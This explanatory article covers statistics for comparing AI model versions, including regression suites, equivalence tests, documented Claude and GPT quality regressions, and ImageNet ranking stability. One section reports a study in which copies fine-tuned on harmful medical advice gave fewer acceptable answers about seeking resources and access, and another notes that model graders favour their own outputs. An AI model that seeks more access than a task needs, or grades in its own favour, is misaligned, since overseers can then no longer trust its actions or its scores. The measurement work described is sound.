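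The size of the effect depends on the task. On SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. The refund assistant only looks up orders and issues refunds, so memory would probably affect its scores even less. Slow responses from the order database might matter more. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this.

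A paired standard error doesn't account for differences between the conditions in which A and B were tested, and adding tasks won't average them out. If the shop tests A on a quiet night and B at a busy hour, the database will be slower in all of B's trials. The shop can avoid this by running both versions at the same time on the same machines, alternating between them. Readers of a public leaderboard can't do that, so Anthropic advises them to be sceptical of leads of less than 3 points until they know that the test setups match.

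### Comparing many versions at once

Suppose the shop tries 20 changes to the assistant's prompt, none of which has a real effect, and compares each with version A. Each change has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such false result would be about 40%. If the team then adopts the best-scoring change and reports its p-value as though it were the only one tested, the p-value is misleading.

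Leaderboards have the same problem, because a ranking of nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. The scores ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Chandrahas corrected for the number of comparisons with Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

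| Higher-ranked model | Next model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 points |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points |

These three gaps were not significant only because of the correction for multiple comparisons. Taken alone, each has a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 by the unpaired formula. But once only these three comparisons remained, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and it wasn't.

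This doesn't show that the models in each pair are equally good. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the models' answers to individual questions were not public. Chandrahas points out that a paired test would probably be more sensitive, so it should leave at most three gaps unresolved. If the correlation between models were similar to that in Miller's examples, all three gaps would probably pass a paired test. Developers who publish results for each question let others settle such cases.

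*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small models using their individual answers to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons and 3 did afterwards. One of those three missed the threshold under another reasonable correction method, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033. In a simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time, almost four times the intended 5%. The rate would have been 26% if the six comparisons were independent, but it was lower because each model takes part in several of them.

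Some recent benchmark reports already correct for multiple comparisons. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested 13 agent configurations on predicting the results of laboratory experiments. Of the 78 pairwise differences, 17 remained statistically significant after Holm's correction, all of them between a group of six stronger configurations and a group of seven weaker ones. The data don't support a full ranking from 1 to 13, so Tu and colleagues report the two groups and say that the order within each is unresolved.

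The shop could correct its 20 comparisons in the same way, although that would make a real improvement harder to detect with only 200 conversations. Alternatively, it could use the existing suite to pick the most promising prompt and then test that prompt alone on new conversations. The prompt's lead will usually be smaller in the second test, because the top scorer in the first tends to owe part of its lead to luck.

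### Finding no difference is not the same as showing equivalence

A team often wants to show that nothing has changed. Suppose the shop tries a cheaper version C, which also passes 170 conversations, with 10 flips in each direction. The difference is zero, and p is 1. But the standard error is still 2.2 points, so C could easily be 3 points worse. If a team treats "no significant difference" as approval, a smaller suite makes approval easier to get. Anthropic has released regressions that its own suites missed.

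To claim equivalence, a team has to name the largest difference it is willing to ignore, then check that the whole 90% interval lies within that bound. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the team tests two claims, that C is not too much worse and that it is not too much better, each at the 5% level. C's interval runs from about −3.7 to 3.7 points, so the shop could call the versions equivalent within 4 points but not within 2. To show equivalence within 1 point, it would need about 2,700 conversations, even if the scores tied exactly.

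If the shop only cares whether B is worse than A, it can check just the lower end of the interval. The 90% interval for B's score minus A's runs from about 0.3 to 7.7 points. The lower end is well above −2, so the shop can say with some confidence that B is not more than 2 points worse than A. This may be enough for a release decision, even though the exact test did not establish that B is better.

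Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, applied an equivalence test to techniques that make language models cheaper to run. Another model rated the answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and before the main run Kaplan set 0.3 points as the smallest difference that would matter. One common technique is to store the model's numbers with less precision. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 gave answers equivalent to the original within that bound. With 3 bits the answers were measurably worse, by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics problems, so a test made up mostly of prose would have understated the damage to a mathematics tutor.

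Fixing the bound in advance matters because a team that has seen the results can almost always find a bound that fits them. If the shop saw C's interval first, it might decide that its tolerance had always been 4 points.

Tu and colleagues report a finding of no improvement more informatively than most, because they also state how large a gain they can rule out. When they raised the reasoning effort of one model, GPT-6 Astra, from medium to maximum, it typically ran almost five times as long without scoring higher. The 95% interval rules out a gain of more than 0.031, on a benchmark where the best configuration scored 0.478 out of 1. Readers can then decide whether a gain that small would have been worth the extra time.

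### Checking the measurement before using it

A statistical formula can't detect a broken harness or a grader that misses the change in question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) adapted the same approach to test whether later training had changed a model's behaviour for the worse. The tests covered tendencies such as refusing harmful requests and not seeking more access than a task requires. The design includes checks that the tests themselves work before they are used to measure a model.

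A null test compares an unchanged model with itself, so the true difference is zero. Kaplan ran this test on 40 versions and settings of the models, having each one answer the questions about seeking resources or access twice. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which is the expected 5%. A much higher rate would have suggested that the analysis was faulty or that the tasks were less independent than they looked. Each of the 30 questions came in six wordings, so Kaplan treated the question, not the wording, as the unit of analysis.

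A test that never detects anything would pass the null test, so Kaplan also used positive controls, which are changes known to be harmful. Kaplan trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, replacing anywhere from none to all of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan compared these copies with the one trained only on correct answers, rather than with the original model, to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of further training. When all of the advice was harmful, the share of acceptable answers about resources and access fell by 12 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 17. A preliminary run had suggested a drop of 18 points, but Kaplan had chosen this group of questions because it showed a large effect in that run, so a smaller effect on new questions was to be expected.

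Kaplan then worked out the smallest change the test could detect. It was about 3 points for the model in its normal mode, where it reasons before answering, and 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning switched off, because the model's answers varied more. Most of the variability came from the models being tested and only 2% to 16% came from the grader, so more questions would have helped much more than a better grader.

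Finally, when no change appears, the design requires stating how large a change could have gone undetected. In the drift study, Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference for "no effect" but acknowledges not having fixed this bound before taking the measurements. The study's equivalence results are therefore weaker than those of the earlier study, although readers can still compare the published intervals with their own tolerance.

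The most surprising result came from a copy whose training data was three quarters harmful. In normal mode, it scored 1.2 points lower than the copy trained on correct advice, with an interval from −3.2 to 1.4, inside the 5-point bound. With reasoning switched off, the same copy scored 30 points lower. Both measurements were sound, but if a company tested the model with reasoning on and then switched it off to save money, its test results would no longer describe the product it was running.

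The refund shop could do most of this in an afternoon. It would compare version A with itself, then remove the paragraph on refund limits from A's prompt and check that the score falls. It would write down how large a drop in score it could accept before comparing A with B. Scores for Kaplan's unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is another reason to run all of these comparisons on the same machines.

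### A nine-point lead that was not luck

A version can have a large, repeatable lead for reasons other than being better. Marius Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, spoke about building reliable agents at a San Francisco conference on 4 June 2026, according to the programme in Arize's *The AI Agent Evals Conference*. Arize sells software for monitoring and testing agents. Its article *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case from Buleandra's work with an AI data analyst, an agent that answers questions by querying a database.

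Buleandra was about to tell Anthropic's researchers that a newer model's nine-point lead over its predecessor was a real gain in ability, but he read the transcripts first. The newer model tended to write queries with LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows the database returns. This is often sensible, but here it also avoided a defect in the harness that was hurting the older model. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the lead disappeared. Arize doesn't say how many tasks the test had or how many of the nine points remained, so the case can't show how common such errors are.

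None of the statistical methods above would have detected this problem. The newer model did score higher, and would have again on a second run. More tasks would have narrowed the interval around the same misleading lead. A null test would also have found nothing, because each model would have behaved consistently when compared with itself.

Pairing makes reading the transcripts manageable, because it picks out the conversations that produced the lead. The shop has 20 flips, so someone can read both versions' transcripts for all of them in a morning. Suppose that in eight of B's 14 wins, A failed because the test database timed out during an order lookup that B happened to skip. With the database repaired, A would pass those eight conversations, and both versions would score 178.

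## How does a suite catch a regression, and why do some get through?

Suppose the shop releases version B and keeps changing it. One month somebody shortens the prompt, and the next month the developer of the model retires it, so the shop has to move to a newer one. Either change could break refunds that used to work. The shop needs a regression suite to find out before customers do.

### Building and running a regression suite

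The shop could run B several times on each of its 200 conversations and select the ones B passes almost every time, say 150. It would then keep these conversations, their graders and the test conditions fixed.

The suite has to run after any change that could affect the assistant's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists a new model version, a new prompt template, a new way of ranking the documents the model retrieves, and a major update to those documents. The checks look for specific problems, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, so the new answers don't have to match the old ones word for word. In a course for engineering teams, Anthropic adds a scheduled run, nightly in its example. A nightly run can also catch changes the shop didn't make, such as an update on the model provider's servers.

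The course gives an example from an insurer whose developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent's instruction file has a line that prohibits logging the full contents of requests and responses, because they can contain personal data. A developer deletes the line to shorten the file. It looks redundant because other safeguards already keep any field tagged as personal out of the logs. The suite then runs a task in which the agent has to add logging to the claim-status service. The agent logs the whole response, including an untagged free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. The general privacy check passes, but a check for logged responses fails, and the line goes back in before the deletion takes effect.

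A regression suite works best with a pass rate near 100%, because random variation is then too small to hide most drops. With 150 tasks, the standard error of the score is 4 points if the pass rate is 60%, but only 0.8 points if it is 99%. A 4-point drop could easily be chance at a 60% pass rate, but would very likely be a real change at 99%.

Even so, the shop shouldn't block a change because of one failure. If each of the 150 conversations passes 99% of the time, all 150 will pass in only about 22% of runs (0.99^150), even when nothing has changed. It's better to rerun the conversations that fail. In a set of five reruns, a conversation that normally passes 99% of the time would fail two or more only about once in a thousand such sets.

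This is also why a suite is still useful once it is saturated, meaning that its scores are too high to show further improvement. A bad prompt can still lower them. The shop can keep using conversations that the assistant has mastered as regression tests, and write harder ones to measure further progress.

A saturated suite can still miss a decline if its tasks are too easy. The assistant might get worse at complicated refunds and still pass every simple one. Tasks that were difficult until recently are especially worth including, because a small loss of ability is more likely to make the assistant fail them.

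Failures in use are the other source of new tasks. Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for an incident write a test for it, which then stays in the suite permanently.

An incident can be hard to reproduce because the model may answer differently the second time and the order records may have changed. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, record what passes between the program and anything unpredictable, such as the model or a database, so that a test can replay some of these exchanges and run the rest live with new code. They tried this on six recorded failures with simulated model calls. In all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the corrected code and harmless changes. Six simulated cases are a small trial, and a replayed answer can't show what a new model would do. To find that out, the shop has to run the model live, and its answers may again vary.

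### Looking behind a rising average

Version B scored higher than version A, but it failed 6 conversations that A had passed. Researchers call these pass-to-fail changes negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures them as a share of all test items, which for B is 6 out of 200, or 3%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items the old version got right, which gives 6 out of 170, or 3.5%. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates with smaller performance gains.

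In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured flips in three OpenAI models by asking each model the same 900 questions, 50 times per question. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
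|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Models got worse at some questions even in the four comparisons where the average rose. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 gained 1.9 points over its predecessor while getting reliably worse at about one question in twelve. Chance doesn't explain this, because Xu and Wu found no false changes when they shuffled the labels showing which model had given which answer and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. But they deliberately chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, so a suite of easy tasks would probably show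 fewer of these changes.

Few teams can run every task 50 times, but one run of each is too few to tell which changes between pass and fail are real. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method from clinical psychology, in which a change in a patient's score counts as reliable only if it exceeds the measurement error. Xu and Wu report that in this earlier work, on small open models, comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

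The shop should therefore rerun its six pass-to-fail conversations before trying to explain them. Suppose each version attempts every conversation ten more times, and four of the six flips turn out to be luck. B fails the other two almost every time, and in both the customer returned only part of an order. The shop can write more conversations about partial returns and see whether B fails those too. *CASPER* (2026) recommends working with groups of related tasks like these. It draws on an earlier argument that one test result is too small a unit for a product whose answers vary, and that the overall average is too coarse.

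At present, the dependable way to find flips is to run both versions on the same tasks. Sheng and Lu used small open models to test whether they could predict which requests an update would break and send only those to the old version. The old model's uncertainty alone didn't identify the broken answers, and no single warning sign worked for every kind of task and every update. When they sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, because the old model gets some requests wrong that the new one can handle.

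### Changes that are not declines

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse, and a new paper seemed to confirm it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

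All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The original test had detected a change in the model's usual guess, which looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

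Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the mixed set, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 99.7% of the numbers composite, so it got about half of them right. Guessing "prime" every time would also have scored 50%, so the March version must have done more than that. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it got about 70% of the composites right. But many of the composites were easy, such as 16,450, which is obviously even. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with small factors and judged both versions equally bad on the rest. The mixed test therefore shows a real decline on easy numbers, but not that the March version could tell whether a difficult number was prime.

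Part of the explanation is that the June version had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its long initial training, and its behaviour, which developers adjust regularly with cheaper further training. A fixed prompt measures behaviour, so a drop in the score can mean the model now needs a different prompt.

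The programming test shows that whether a change counts as a regression can depend on the user. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's answers to 50 problems that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, probably to make it display well in a chat window, and these stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The June version was therefore better for someone reading the answers in a chat window, but broken for a company feeding them straight into other software. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that users whose product has stopped working will take little comfort in hearing that the capability still exists.

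Formatting still affects comparisons between models newer than these versions of GPT-4. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading rules. Xu and Wu found that the gap shrank to 0.04 points when the grader tolerated small differences in format.

The grader's rule also determines which changes count as worse. In OpenAI's phone notification example, the grader had instructions to prefer summaries that are "concise and snappy". If users had wanted more detail, the longer summaries would have been an improvement, but the score would still have fallen.

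Some very sensitive methods show only that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes sending a model the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. By comparing averages over repeated requests, the researchers could detect as little as one step of further training. Running this check every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at the prices they used, compared with $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. The shop could use it as an alarm, but would still have to run its refund conversations to find out whether the change mattered.

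### How a serious fault can barely move the average

Other regressions get through because they affect too few requests. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what happened:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and it reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.
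- On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting that sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious errors.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed an old fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

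Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and it released changes first to small "canary" groups. These checks didn't stop any of the three faults. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Staff noticed the compiler fault in the Haiku 3.5 model, and user reports then led them to suspect it in Opus 3.

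Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. It relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass the task. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't seem to have a common cause.

The routing error might have had little effect on an average score. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were, so suppose that success on those requests fell from 90% to 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average would fall by 0.008 × 30, or 0.24 points. If 10% of tasks change result between runs, a paired comparison would need about 136,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. With 16% of requests affected, the average would fall by 4.8 points, and about 330 tasks would be enough.

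The same fault would be easy to find by comparing the two kinds of server directly, because the gap would be 30 points and about 30 tasks on each kind would usually reveal it. But the team would first have to suspect that the kind of server made a difference.

The average also gives a poor idea of what individual users experienced. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Most users noticed nothing, but follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so an unlucky user could get bad answers throughout a conversation.

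OpenAI had a related problem in July 2026. Xu and Wu cite a public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that, before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and missed unusual cases in which usage was much higher.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Willison (2026), an independent developer, observed that the complaints were justified, even though the models had not caused the problems. Anthropic's API, which gives other developers direct access to the models, was unaffected.

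On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. The setting controls how long the model reasons. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

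On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to speed up sessions that a user resumed after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude had less and less record of why it had done what it did. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Users noticed that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

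On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression in the chosen evaluations. Users were complaining about quality in general, but their complaints didn't identify the instruction as a cause. To investigate, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each one with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

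The investigation had begun in early March, but at first neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files, in which Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified.

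### How far the remedies would have helped

After the brevity instruction, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's prompt and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. The broader set matters more here, because the narrower one had shown no regression in weeks of testing, much as OpenAI's checks had missed GPT-4o's flattery.

Testing a prompt line by line, which researchers call ablation, takes many trials. If 10% of tasks flip, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 860 tasks, so testing every line of a 100-line prompt would take about 86,000 trials. Among that many comparisons, some drops will be due to chance. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error for its 3% result, although a drop in two models is less likely to be luck than a drop in one. Anthropic lost little by withdrawing an instruction that only saved some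 words, so it could reasonably act without stronger evidence.

Ablation can also miss lines that do harm together. Anthropic says the brevity instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines both push the model towards short answers, removing only one may make little difference.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and added pre-release tests for unexpected characters. A test for Thai characters in English answers is easy to run and would catch that fault if it returned, but it wouldn't detect a routing error. Even a very sensitive test can detect a fault only if it reaches the faulty server. With 0.8% of requests affected, a test sent once an hour would reach that server about once every five days.

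Anthropic also decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. Test requests then go through the same routing as users' requests, which a test on a separate, correctly configured server can't reproduce. To catch a rare fault, the team still needs many requests or a record of which server answered each one. To catch the Claude Code bug, production tests would have needed a task in which the user leaves for an hour and comes back.

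OpenAI used tests of this kind in October 2025, when users complained about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team's own use of the product and its main product metrics had shown no immediate evidence of a problem. The team tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them. It also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team evaluated two months of prompt changes and found no regression, which helped it rule out those changes as a cause.

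Some of the apparent decline in Codex may have come from how people were using it. In long sessions, the program summarises the conversation and continues from the summary, and this was happening in a growing share of sessions. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries increased. A suite of short tasks would give the same score every month while users whose sessions were getting longer got worse results. Tibo found no single large fault that explained the complaints, and attributed them to changing behaviour and smaller problems.

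OpenAI also moved all of its internal users onto the version its customers use, and Anthropic promised to do the same for a larger share of its staff. Using that version would have made the bug in resumed sessions easier to notice, since internal experiments had partly hidden it.

For changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, Anthropic now plans a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which it watches a change for a while before releasing it more widely. A soak period gives people time to leave sessions idle and return to them. But the canary groups of 2025 were already a form of gradual rollout, and the faults still got through. A problem that affects 0.8% of all requests will affect only a few requests from a small group.

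Staggered releases can also make a fault harder to trace, because users have different versions at the same time. The team needs to know which version and which hardware produced each bad answer. OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command to record this, so engineers could trace a reported conversation to the machine that handled it.

### When the tests were right and the decision was wrong

These remedies would have done less to prevent the mistake with the effort setting. InfoQ writes that Anthropic's internal evaluations caught none of the three problems in Claude Code, but medium effort had given slightly less intelligent answers in those evaluations. Anthropic judged that shorter waits were worth the loss, and many users disagreed.

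The shop would face a similar choice if a cheaper model answered customers in 5 seconds instead of 20 but had a pass rate 2 points lower. A larger suite could measure the loss more precisely, but only customers could tell the shop whether the shorter wait made up for it.

The tests may also have understated the loss. A slight average drop could include a large drop on the hardest problems, and people who use Claude Code mainly for those would notice it most. Anthropic doesn't break the result down by difficulty, so it's unclear whether this happened.

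Users' behavior would not have easily answered the question either. After the first complaints, Anthropic added notices and a control that made the effort setting easier to change, yet most users stayed on medium. They may have been satisfied with it, or they may have left the default alone, as people often do. Anthropic changed its mind after more customers said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

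## Why do rankings carry over to new tests better than scores do?

Suppose the shop learns that 10 of the 16 conversations both versions failed had a faulty rule, like the one for gift cards, and that both versions had handled all 10 correctly. With the rules repaired, A passes 180 conversations instead of 170 and B passes 188 instead of 178. Each score rises by 5 points, to 90% and 94%, and B still leads by eight conversations. The faulty rules didn't affect the comparison, but they led the shop to wrongly count A as unacceptable, because A's original score of 85% was below the shop's threshold of 88%.

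### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Let q be the score a version would get from a faultless suite, and e the error that the real suite adds. If the error is the same for both versions, it cancels when the shop subtracts one score from the other:

(q_B + e) − (q_A + e) = q_B − q_A

A fault in a test can change the size of one version's lead over another without changing which version is ahead. Many faults squeeze or stretch the scores, giving each version a × q + b, where q is the score it deserves and a and b are the same for every version. Version B's lead over version A is then a × (q_B − q_A), so if B is better, it still scores higher as long as a is positive. Suppose the grader decides a random fifth of the conversations by coin toss. A version that deserves 90% then gets about 82% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50), and one that deserves 94% gets about 85.2%. The better version still leads,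 but by 3.2 points instead of 4, which makes the lead harder to tell from luck.

Errors don't cancel when they affect one version more than the other. Suppose people would approve 80% of the replies from each of two versions, A and B. B's replies are longer and warmer, a style the model grader tends to favor. The grader approves every good reply, but it also approves a quarter of B's bad replies and a twentieth of A's. B then scores 85% and A 81%, and the 4-point lead comes entirely from the grader's errors. The harness defect in Buleandra's data-analyst test was this kind of error because it lowered only the older model's score.

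Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that language models used as graders favour themselves. The shop should therefore be suspicious if version B runs on the same model as the grader. Statisticians can correct a grader's bias with a small number of human verdicts. But when the new model is at least as good as the grader, Hardt writes, the best possible correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human verdicts.

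The shop can check for this problem by having a colleague grade a sample of replies from each version and counting the grader's mistakes separately for A and B. A combined agreement rate could be high even if all the mistakes favoured one version.

### Two tests of ImageNet

The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from image classification. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers measured progress in computer vision by the share of its test images that a model put in the correct category, out of 1,000. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. They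 ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 points. That is about as much as the field had gained in five years. The order of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
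| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop, and their results best fit the explanation that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to the original figures. Bad luck in the choice of images could account for about 1 point. The third explanation was that researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the original test images. If that had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most because they had gone through the most adjustment, but they lost slightly less than the early ones.

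The extra difficulty affected all the models in nearly the same way. A straight line predicts a model's new accuracy well from its old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

This formula has the same form as a × q + b in the previous example. Because it subtracts 20.2, the original scores are useless as a forecast of accuracy on new photographs, but the models stay in the same order, and a lead of 1 point grows to 1.11. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points and the line was steeper, with a slope of 1.69.

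The ranking was less reliable at the top, where the models' scores were close together. The models originally ranked first and fourth were 0.4 points apart, and the fourth came first on the new images. A team choosing between two versions with similar scores can't expect them to rank in the same order on a new test.

The rebuilt test also had a lot in common with the old one, including the website, the categories and the way people chose the labels. The models that Recht and colleagues tested had also all learned from ImageNet's training images. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) removed these similarities in *ImageNot*. They assembled 1,000 categories that don't appear in ImageNet, each with 1,000 images that a program had gathered from the web. Software picked the images by comparing their captions with the category definitions, and nobody checked the results, so many labels were wrong. The two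 collections were so different that a model could identify which one an image came from 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on the new images. Because they knew which order would make a striking result, they fixed the rules for adjusting the models in advance and gave every design the same budget. The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to 60% on the new images, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

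Some of the nine designs, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, score almost the same on ImageNet, so the exact match in order may be partly luck. When Salaudeen and Hardt repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, the margins of error of many of the best models overlapped. They also cite earlier work in which rankings did not fully carry over to some older and smaller datasets. Because they retrained every model, they tested whether a design is better, not whether a finished model will do better on images unlike those it was trained on.

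A stable ranking doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that rankings on ImageNet stay much the same under several ways of scoring, but it also cites an estimate that about 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. One photograph shows a dog on a street. A model whose five guesses include "street sign" and two breeds of schnauzer gets no credit for it, although all five are plausible. Such images lower every model's score, but a reader can't tell that from the ranking.

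### Rankings as the main product of benchmarks

From results like these, Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Accuracy figures seldom replicate even on a similar dataset, whereas the order of the models often replicates on a very different one. This would also help explain why the field progressed even though researchers put their test data online and competed over it for years, against statisticians' advice to lock it away. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

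Salaudeen and Hardt go further and argue that the main purpose of a benchmark should be to produce robust rankings. That is reasonable for a researcher deciding which design to build on, because the decision depends only on which one is better. But they acknowledge that their result does not extend to benchmarks used to give valid scores of what a model can do.

The refund shop needs both. It can use a ranking to choose B over A, but not to judge whether B is fit to handle customers' money. The ranking could stay the same even if every assistant on the market sent twice as many refunds to the wrong person.

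### Language models arrive unequally prepared

The models that competed on ImageNet all learned from the same training images. But language models learn from different collections of text, which their developers often keep secret, and some collections contain far more material resembling a given test than others. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has revised harder than a stronger one. The result then reflects both ability and preparation, in proportions that differ from one test to the next.

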